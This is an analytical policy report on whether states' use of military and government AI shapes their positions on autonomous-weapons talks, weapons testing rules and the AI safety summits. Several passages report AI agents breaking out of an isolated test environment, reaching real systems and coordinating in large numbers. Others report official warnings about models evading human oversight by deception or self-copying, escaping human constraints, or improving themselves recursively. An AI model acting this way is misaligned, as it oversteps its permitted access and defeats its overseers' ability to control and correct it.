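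Some observers blamed competition from the UN, where resolutions on military AI had begun in 2024. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, two of the summits' organisers, had sponsored those resolutions. That shows the organisers did not see the UN as a rival, but other governments could still have preferred a forum open to every state. At a meeting in Geneva in June, most of the states present wanted a new UN process. Kenya announced the 2027 Nairobi summit at the same meeting, so the organisers had not given up on the summits.

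No single explanation accounts for the whole list. The declarations' growing detail and tension between allies are the best-supported explanations, because people involved in the summit mentioned both and the timing fits. Neither explanation implies that states with more military AI should be less willing to sign, except where the details would restrict systems they already have.

### What a free signature reveals

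Endorsement is a weaker measure of how far states support limits on military AI than RSIS suggests in treating it as a "barometer". Austria, which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons soon, and South Korea, which has not asked for one, are on the same list of endorsers. In 2023 the list included both the United States and China. When signing requires nothing of a government, it can sign whether or not it intends to change its practice, so its signature does not show its intention.

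Declining to sign is slightly more informative than signing, because the government gives up easy good publicity. But it may think the text too strong or too weak, dislike the forum, or want to avoid annoying an ally. Changes by the same state between texts reveal more, if the difference between the texts is clear. The lists of signatories rule out a simple explanation in only a few cases. One is China, which still refused to sign after the nuclear clause was removed, so that clause alone can't explain its refusal.

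What states do after signing is better evidence. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the second text would achieve little unless governments committed resources to carrying it out. The Pathways makes follow-through easier to check than the earlier texts did, because others can see whether a government has named an official responsible for military AI or published how it reviews its weapons. Britain's case shows that signing settles little by itself. It endorsed the Pathways, and its new government has since stepped up its plans for military AI. Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026) was still making the case for safeguards at home.

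## Do heavy users ask for better testing instead of limits?

No heavy user clearly fits the claim that experience with AI weapons leads a state to ask for stricter testing and weaker prohibitions. The United States comes closest, having promoted testing abroad for years, often using wording from its own weapons policy. But it had opposed a ban all along, and in September 2026 its diplomats reportedly helped to remove references to reliability from the Geneva text. Many of those now asking for stricter testing rules also want prohibitions.

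The claim that heavy users ask for better testing instead of limits is plausible enough to examine. An army that has fielded an automated weapon knows how the weapon fails, and a rule requiring testing lets the army keep it.

### What testing a weapon involves

Engineers first check that a system meets its specification, the written list of what it should do. For a naval anti-missile gun, they might confirm that the software fires only at fast objects heading for the ship. Testers then try the whole system in realistic conditions, with ordinary crews, bad weather and colleagues playing an enemy who jams or deceives it. A gun can meet its specification and still fail the second test, because the specification left out something that happens in war.

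Once the weapon is in service, the armed forces monitor it for faults and for changes in how and where they use it. They also retest it after software changes, because fixing one function can break another. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and focus the retesting on those.

Machine learning makes testing harder. Nobody can completely specify what a tank looks like to a camera, so developers train the system on thousands of examples, from which it derives its own criteria. Those criteria are spread over millions of numerical settings that a tester cannot read as rules. The tester can count the system's mistakes on a set of pictures, but the count holds only for conditions like those in the pictures. Snow or a new kind of camouflage may cause errors that did not appear in any test. Retraining the system to recognise tanks in snow can also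 change how it classifies everything else, so much of the earlier testing may no longer apply.

Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing in any weapon. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. These figures assume that the trials resemble combat, but an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

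Simulation can provide millions of trials cheaply, but a simulator contains only the situations its designers thought of. When a draft of the Geneva text recommended "realistic simulations", Stop Killer Robots cautioned against basing tests on them.

### From the Patriot deaths to a Pentagon directive

The best-known failures of an automated American weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In both cases the system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

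The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its Tornado investigation in 2004. Patriot's software had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew of the Patriot battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had poor contact with headquarters because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms.

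In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot units possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could kill someone. No practical programme of live trials could have ruled out an error that rare.

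More testing would not have solved everything, because the Army went to war with a fault it had already found. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on targets the operators did not mean to hit. The directive's list of causes begins with human error and failed interaction between people and machines, which closely matches the Patriot findings. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, later used the Patriot shootdowns as a leading example of the risks of autonomous weapons. The Patriot case likely influenced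 the directive, but this is not certain, because the directive does not mention Patriot and came nine years after the deaths.

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that misbehaves. Changes made after the first round of operational tests need appropriate retesting to make sure that safety features still work, and some may require new trials of the whole weapon.

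Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three check the test results, whether crews are adequately trained and whether the legal review is complete. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for "urgent military need".

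The senior reviews, the directive's most demanding check, do not apply to weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, provided they fire only at objects and not at people. A Patriot battery protecting a base, the kind of weapon behind the 2003 deaths, would probably be exempt, although it would still have to pass the tests. The directive also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, which could include a programme that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

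The 2023 revision is poor evidence that further experience had made the Pentagon stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found no radical change from 2012. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the timing came from a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also said the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover early research and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense.

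On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI for national security to be reliable and controllable, gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and calls for plans for an AI test range. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive.

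A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire. Gallego also feared that an adversary might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians, to get the host country to restrict or close its bases to American forces. If he is right, even a government that cares only about its own military power has a reason to test thoroughly.

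### The directive's language in Geneva

American diplomats took this policy to the UN expert group. In a 2018 working paper on how people and machines interact, they presented rigorous testing, trained personnel and clear controls as ways to reduce unintended engagements. The United States gave similar advice in its later proposals with allies such as Australia, Britain and Japan.

Some of the directive's vocabulary appears in the draft the expert group was using by the end of 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls on states to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The Pentagon defines "unintended engagement" in its own policy, though the resemblance doesn't prove who proposed each phrase.

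The disputed exemption is for weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets". The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank or a general class of target. The chair of the Geneva talks explained the exemption in almost the same way on the last day. The United States could therefore accept his narrow reading without giving up anything its own policy allowed.

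The table compares the directive with that draft and with the Pathways to Action, the text of the 2026 REAIM summit.

| | US directive, 2023 | Geneva draft, December 2025 | REAIM Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The armed services and defence agencies must | States "should" | States, companies and others are invited to "promote" testing |
| Against what? | Realistic conditions and an adapting enemy | Expected use, including realistic simulations | Requirements in proportion to benefits and risks, for defined uses |
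| What follows a change? | Appropriate retesting | A legal check, if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | States "consider" updating their risk assessments |
| Do others see the results? | No requirement to publish them | No; states may exchange practices on legal reviews | No; states may share methods for reviews and risk assessments |
| Who checks? | The Pentagon's test office, and senior officials for some weapons | No outside body | No outside body |

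The two international texts set lower expectations for states than the American policy does, except that they allow for voluntary sharing of some methods. Acheson reports that some observers told the chair in January 2026 that testing, training and legal reviews should be obligations instead of recommendations. A few also worried about AI systems that developers update continuously, and wanted new training and technical support with each modification. Stop Killer Robots wanted a legal review after every modification, not only "significant" ones.

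The critics got part of what they wanted on legal reviews. A statement by Turkey in the United Nations transcript shows that the draft paragraph on reviews used the word "must" by the last evening of the September session. Turkey accepted this on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, opposing a treaty more clearly than its voting record suggests. Turkey is a heavy user that accepts national reviews and rejects international limits, but it did not ask for stricter testing and only agreed, with reservations, to what others had proposed.

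On testing, the adopted report is harder to read as a success for anyone. The chair said the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the United Nations transcript of the following week's meeting. However, the late cuts had removed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which are the properties a tester would measure. Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that understanding a weapon's effects depends on those four properties.

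The REAIM text is better evidence that some users want testing. Ukraine, Pakistan and Turkey all endorsed it, and it calls on states to promote robust testing and on armed forces to tie each system to "defined use cases" for which they have tested it. The Pentagon has a similar principle, that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", but the United States declined to sign. REAIM also warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, which makes a promise to test less reassuring. And since states with hardly any military AI endorsed the same text, the endorsements do not show that using military AI led states to want testing.

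For the claim to hold, a state would have to ask for more on testing and also soften its support for prohibition. The United States asked for more on testing up to 2023, but it had never supported a prohibition. China pressed less urgently for its proposed ban but did not make testing its main alternative. Russia resisted new rules on both testing and prohibition.

### Half the staff at the Pentagon's test office

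Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it doubted that the armed services could fairly judge weapons they wanted to buy. The 2023 directive relies heavily on this office. The office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them, approves test plans for major programmes and can order new trials after a software change.

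In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He described the eliminated functions as redundant or not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, so the cut did not necessarily mean fewer trials, but it left fewer people outside the services to question how realistic those trials were as the Pentagon prepared to field AI much faster.

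There is no good evidence that the cut changed what American diplomats asked for. Neither the Geneva draft nor the REAIM text required a state to have an independent test office, so the United States could have accepted both with half the office's staff or none. The cut covered testing of all weapons and fits the same preference for speed as the AI strategy that followed in January 2026. That preference may well have influenced the diplomats too, but the smaller staff probably did not.

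A more direct explanation is that American negotiators may not have wanted to accept international wording while the Pentagon was still rewriting its own directive on the subject. Trump's 90-day deadline for the rewrite fell on 3 September, one day before the reliability requirement disappeared from the text in Geneva. This is speculation, since no official has publicly made the connection. But it would help explain why a government that demanded reliable AI from its own agencies in June reportedly had the word removed from an international text in September.

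### A real limit, or a way to avoid one?

Testing can stop a weapon, which the Geneva talks have yet to do. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with radar and computer-controlled aiming, after realistic trials showed that it added too little to existing defences. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

Supporters of testing rules can also argue that users know what to test for. Before 2003, a diplomat drafting a rule for Patriot would probably have asked whether a person could stop the launch. The investigations found that having this ability was not enough, because crews had learned to trust the system's classification and had little time to question it. A useful rule would also require the Army to train crews on false alarms and to test the weapon with its communications down. Armies learn such details by operating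 weapons, and they can share them with states that have not had the same accidents.

The main objection is that each state judges for itself whether it has done enough. The Pentagon defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it decides what is acceptable. It has said little about how it applies this standard. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unanswered questions about which weapons had gone through senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still disclosing little. American legislators have begun to press for more information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists a section of the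 defence act on notification when the Pentagon waives its reviews. Foreign governments cannot impose such rules on the Pentagon.

Testing also cannot settle which weapons are acceptable. It can screen out a drone that often attacks the wrong people, but a drone that reliably found and killed the people its users chose would pass. Better testing is therefore no substitute for the ban that the ICRC (2026) wants on weapons that target people, even if users test honestly.

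Testing rules therefore limit what a country's military can do if its testers are independent and its commanders act on the results. Internationally, the rules are little more than a promise, because a rival cannot tell whether a test was rigorous or careless. Opponents of a treaty lose little by making that promise, so it is striking that the United States helped weaken even this part of the text.

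Letting others see the results would make the promise more credible but, like other inspections, could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. An enemy who knew which flight paths Patriot misclassified as missiles could use them to waste its ammunition or provoke attacks on friendly aircraft. States could start with less sensitive information, such as how many trials they ran, in what conditions, and whether they retested after an update, and they could share more with allies than with rivals. Some disclosure is possible, since Britain published its summary of the Tornado accident, including the faults in Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, while the American system was still in service.

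## Does government use of AI shape positions at the AI safety summits?

Growing government use of AI can't by itself explain Britain's position on the most serious risks, because use rose steadily from 2023 to 2026 while the position shifted back and forth. In 2023 Britain persuaded 27 other countries to acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe. It refused to sign a vaguer declaration in 2025, signed an even vaguer one in February 2026, and called for international guardrails that November. India and the United Arab Emirates, which have also adopted AI quickly, signed at all four summits. The United States and China both changed their positions, but the timing fits other explanations better.

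### What the governments agreed

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments recognised that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) covers deliberate misuse and loss of control, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Governments promised to study the risks and develop policies, each choosing its own approach.

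Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), ministers issued a statement warning of models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of such models. They also planned to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

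That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments praised the two earlier meetings and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity". Most of the text is about jobs, energy and access to AI.

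The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi does not contain the word "risk". In it, governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomed a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. Companies' promises also shifted away from risk. In Seoul, 16 companies had agreed to set limits on severe risk and not to release models that exceeded those limits. In New Delhi, companies undertook to gather evidence on how people use AI and its effects on jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

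| Text | Gravest danger named | Testing | States | Major powers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or not | Mainly the developers' responsibility | 28 | Russia |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Outside evaluations; thresholds for severe risk | 27 | China, Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | Harm to reliable information | Nothing new | 57 on an early list | Britain, United States, Russia |
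| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Voluntary sharing of tools | 87 | None |

More states signed as the commitments became less demanding, but the numbers of signatories are not strictly comparable because Britain had invited only a small group to Bletchley. Later counts for the last two summits are also slightly higher. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives a total of more than 90 countries and organisations.

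China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Britain and the United States either both signed or both declined at each summit. Ukraine signed all four texts and Israel signed three, even though both make heavy military use of AI.

The next summit after New Delhi is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, with participants from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke there for about 40 governments and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Governments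 can create these dangers through their own use of AI, and the dangers ministers named in Seoul were quite different.

### Why Britain refused in Paris

In the autumn of 2023, as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 British government bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. The government then deliberately expanded its use of AI. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, although a separate evaluation at the business department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, adopted a plan to spread AI throughout public services.

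Britain also signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with Google Cloud and OpenAI in July. The OpenAI agreement mentioned justice, defence and education as possible uses. The government was now a prospective customer of the companies whose models it tested.

Less than a month after adopting the plan, Britain declined to sign the summit statement in Paris. The statement restricted nothing, so a government that wanted to protect its own use of AI would have had no reason to refuse. The government said the text was too weak, with too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also mentioned "opportunity", which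 suggests that safety was not its only concern. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the complaints about governance and security to a member of the House of Lords that July and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

In the Law Gazette's view, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the statement for opposite reasons. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could not tell which part of it the British government disagreed with.

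The explanation that Britain refused to sign in 2025 because the text was too weak on governance and security looks even less convincing after New Delhi, where it signed a text in 2026 with even less about both. Downing Street denied in 2025 that its refusal was about the United States, but following Washington's lead would account for both decisions. Britain may also have signed in New Delhi because it had concluded a trade agreement with India the previous July and did not want to spoil its host's summit over a document that imposed no commitments.

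Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had set it up in 2023 to test frontier models. Kyle said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He announced the agreement with Anthropic the same day, so critics could easily suspect that the government was putting business first. But the institute kept working on the subjects that had dominated the Bletchley summit, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Britain had narrowed what it meant by safety but was no less concerned about severe risk. The United States made a similar change that June, renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

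British domestic law gives more support to the argument that using AI softens a government's position. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. A year later Twycross still described legislation as an ambition, and in October 2026 ministers were only exploring how a cybersecurity bill might cover AI that escapes human control. A government that hopes AI companies will improve its public services has a reason to put off regulating them. The Guardian reported another reason in February 2025, that ministers were delaying a bill to stay close to the Trump administration. The delay alone doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

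### Britain asks for more

Britain's tone changed in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that agents had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached real systems and coordinated with one another, in one case hundreds of them over several days (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He was fairly reassuring. All the incidents had happened during testing or development, and he thought ordinary security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

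Narayan also promised that as Britain invested in using more powerful AI, it would invest "in parallel" in understanding and controlling it. The next month the government extended the use of frontier models in its own cyber defences, after two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It also began looking at how organisations should report near misses and how to respond if agents caused a major incident.

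British ministers had not settled what they wanted from other countries. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) found the institute in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew, because it is also Britain's link to the United States and China on frontier models.

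Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, was much more alarmed by the end of November than Narayan had been in September. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him on 29 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its finding that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

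The next day Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
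- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Seoul statement already included outside checks, and it mentioned human intervention as a safeguard that developers might build in. Prompt reporting of incidents goes further than anything the ministers agreed in 2024. Burnham did not say whether the compact would be binding. Britain's position on severe risk is clearly stricter than when it signed in New Delhi, but only modestly stricter than it was in Seoul.

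A change of prime minister explains at most part of the shift in tone, because much of it happened between September and November, under Burnham. New evidence of danger fits those dates better. Besides the institute's letter, a cyberattack on the welfare department had just forced services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also said Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

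This evidence came mostly from people who test models and from attackers, and very little came from the government's routine use of AI. The institute's own incident is the closest example of a failure by a government user, but it happened in an experiment in which the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access. Still, Britain was asking for more international rules while it used more AI, which counts against the idea that civilian adoption makes a government reluctant to support such rules.

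Hosting also matters. Britain asked for the most in 2023 and 2024, when it hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, and again as it prepared to lead the G20. It asked for little when France and India ran the summits. A prime minister about to host other leaders needs a proposal for them, and Britain's testing institute makes AI safety an obvious choice. The G20 presidency can explain why Burnham wanted a compact, but not why the institute's scientists were worried.

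Other leaders were alarmed before Burnham's speech. In September, heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies*.

### India and the Emirates

Few measures of government AI use have been published. For an index published in early 2026, the research company Public First surveyed more than 3,000 public servants in ten countries. India came near the top and Britain around the middle. Such surveys measure whether officials use AI tools and feel confident with them, not whether their ministries depend on AI. They probably reach more office workers in big cities than village clerks.

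The best-known figure for the Emirates measures AI use across the population rather than in government. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people there were using AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 39% in Britain and less than 20% in India. India nonetheless ranks high for AI use by public servants, so national use can be a poor guide to government use. The Emirati government does have large plans for AI. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Abu Dhabi, the biggest emirate, adopted a strategy in January 2025 to build AI into all its government services by 2027.

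Both countries signed every time, accepting language on severe risk in Seoul and its absence in New Delhi, so their signatures are almost no evidence of what they wanted. The Emirates do show that a fast adopter of AI need not follow the United States, since they signed in Paris when it did not, even though their data centres depend on American chips.

India's record is more informative because India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, which gave it influence over the drafting. The New Delhi text supports wide-scale adoption and affordable access to computing power, data and models, but it omits severe risk. India had begun to use AI in public services, such as translation between its many official languages, and wanted to do much more. Nothing agreed in Seoul would have stopped it, because the ministers there were concerned with frontier models and India was not building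 any close to their thresholds. It is therefore hard to explain the omission as a way to protect systems that Indian officials already used.

Economic rivalry is a better explanation than government use of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped middle powers could keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A country short of computing power has more to gain from a declaration on access than from one on the dangers of models that other countries build. India also wanted both the United States and China to sign. They did, as did Russia, but demanding language on risk might have kept the United States or China from signing.

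### Rules that stop at national security

As in the talks on autonomous weapons, governments can promote strict rules that exempt their own most sensitive uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed AI law of any major economy, does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

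This exemption widened during the negotiations. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states' governments added defence and national security in the position they adopted in December 2022. They had a legal argument, since the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. But they also ran the police and intelligence services that would otherwise have had to comply, and a wider exemption is what one would expect if they were protecting their own use of AI.

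The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. The convention treats two kinds of security use differently:

| Use | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities protecting its national security interests | Each party may choose, but its activities must still respect international law, including human rights |
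| National defence | Such matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention" | Wholly outside |

The exclusion of defence cannot be a response to governments' use of AI, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already kept defence out of its work. The negotiators wrote the national security option for this convention, however, and it allows a state that uses AI for surveillance to sign without having to apply the convention to that surveillance.

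Governments quietly left military AI out of the AI safety summits. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil applications, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Seoul ministers wrote about frameworks for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which would exclude a model that a government built or commissioned for secret use. Military AI has its own forum in REAIM, so there was a practical reason for the separation. But the ministers' concern about systems that evade human oversight would apply equally to a classified system.

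When Britain complained that the Paris statement neglected national security, it meant the threat that AI poses to a state, not what a state's own security services do with AI. Governments have been much more willing to discuss that threat than their security services' use of AI. The summit declarations would not apply to an intelligence agency's use of AI, so an agency could greatly expand that use without giving its country's diplomats any reason to oppose a declaration. The summits are therefore a poor place to look for any effect of security use on a government's position.

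### The United States tests at home and refuses rules abroad

American civilian agencies took up AI quickly under President Biden, listing more than 1,700 uses in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. The United States also signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul while he was president. It refused to sign the Paris statement 22 days after President Trump took office, much too soon for any change in the agencies' use of AI to have caused the refusal.

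The Trump administration gave no official reason for not signing the Paris summit's declaration, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States did sign the New Delhi summit's text, but this was not a return to its position under Biden. The text contained no obligations, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in New Delhi that the administration rejected global governance of AI altogether.

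At home, the same administration moved somewhat towards control. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

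Trump did not extend this to other countries. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he had told reporters that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China.

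New evidence of danger probably explains much of the change at home. In tests the British institute published in May, the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The US administration had come to office promising to remove barriers to AI, and it is unlikely to have begun examining models before release without some such reason. But if evidence were the only reason, the United States should also have wanted other countries to test their models, since a dangerous Chinese model would be no safer than a dangerous American one.

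Rivalry explains why the US administration has not asked for an international rule. Early access to models is valuable to a government that doesn't share it, and an international rule could slow American companies or let foreigners see their work. The government's own use of AI may also play a small part, because officials who see a model before its release can start planning how to use it to defend their networks. The administration has not ruled out all cooperation. The Cabinet Office reported in October that the British institute was evaluating the latest models after working with their developers and the US government. That arrangement gives an ally some assurance without binding the United States.

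### China's warnings about control

Chinese local governments rushed to install models from the company DeepSeek in early 2025, and one district of Shenzhen announced 70 AI "employees" to handle paperwork. That August, the central government set a target of 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. As announced, this was among the fastest official adoption drives in the world.

Chinese officials have since spoken more about danger. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In the same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving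 itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Neither the essay nor the plan is a negotiating position. A warning in a party journal can prepare officials for a change of policy, but it can also have no effect on policy. Chinese AI law mainly concerns domestic control, and some of it came before the rush to adopt AI. Since August 2023 China has required security assessments for chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion, largely to keep politically unwelcome content away from the public. The government's concern with controlling AI therefore did not begin with officials using it, although the new worry about models escaping control is distinct from censorship.

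The essay refers to the behaviour of recent models, so new evidence is the most natural explanation for it. It appeared a few months after the American and British incidents became public. Rivalry could also have encouraged its publication. China's best models are some months behind the leading American ones, so an international limit on the most advanced systems would restrict American companies first. As with military AI, China would rather settle the rules at the UN, where the United States and its allies have less control over the text.

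China's response to Burnham's proposal for independent checks on developers could show how serious the new concern is. China is a member of the G20, and checks by outside experts would have to cover Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. If China accepted them, rivalry would be a much less convincing explanation for its warnings. If it endorsed human control but insisted on inspecting its companies itself, it would be taking much the same position as the United States.

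## Across all states, is it use of AI that explains the positions?

States whose armed forces use AI heavily are much less likely than others to vote for negotiations on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 8 of 12 such states opposed the key paragraph of a UN resolution or abstained on it, compared with 10 of 141 other states. But the gap shrinks as the definition of an AI user widens, and the heavy users whose votes changed between 2023 and 2025 moved in different directions. Having nuclear weapons also predicts the votes about as well as using AI does.

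### Who counts the positions

The most widely quoted count comes from Automated Decision Research. In April 2025 it listed 129 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, 12 opposed and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute. The 12 opposed were Australia, Belarus, Britain, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

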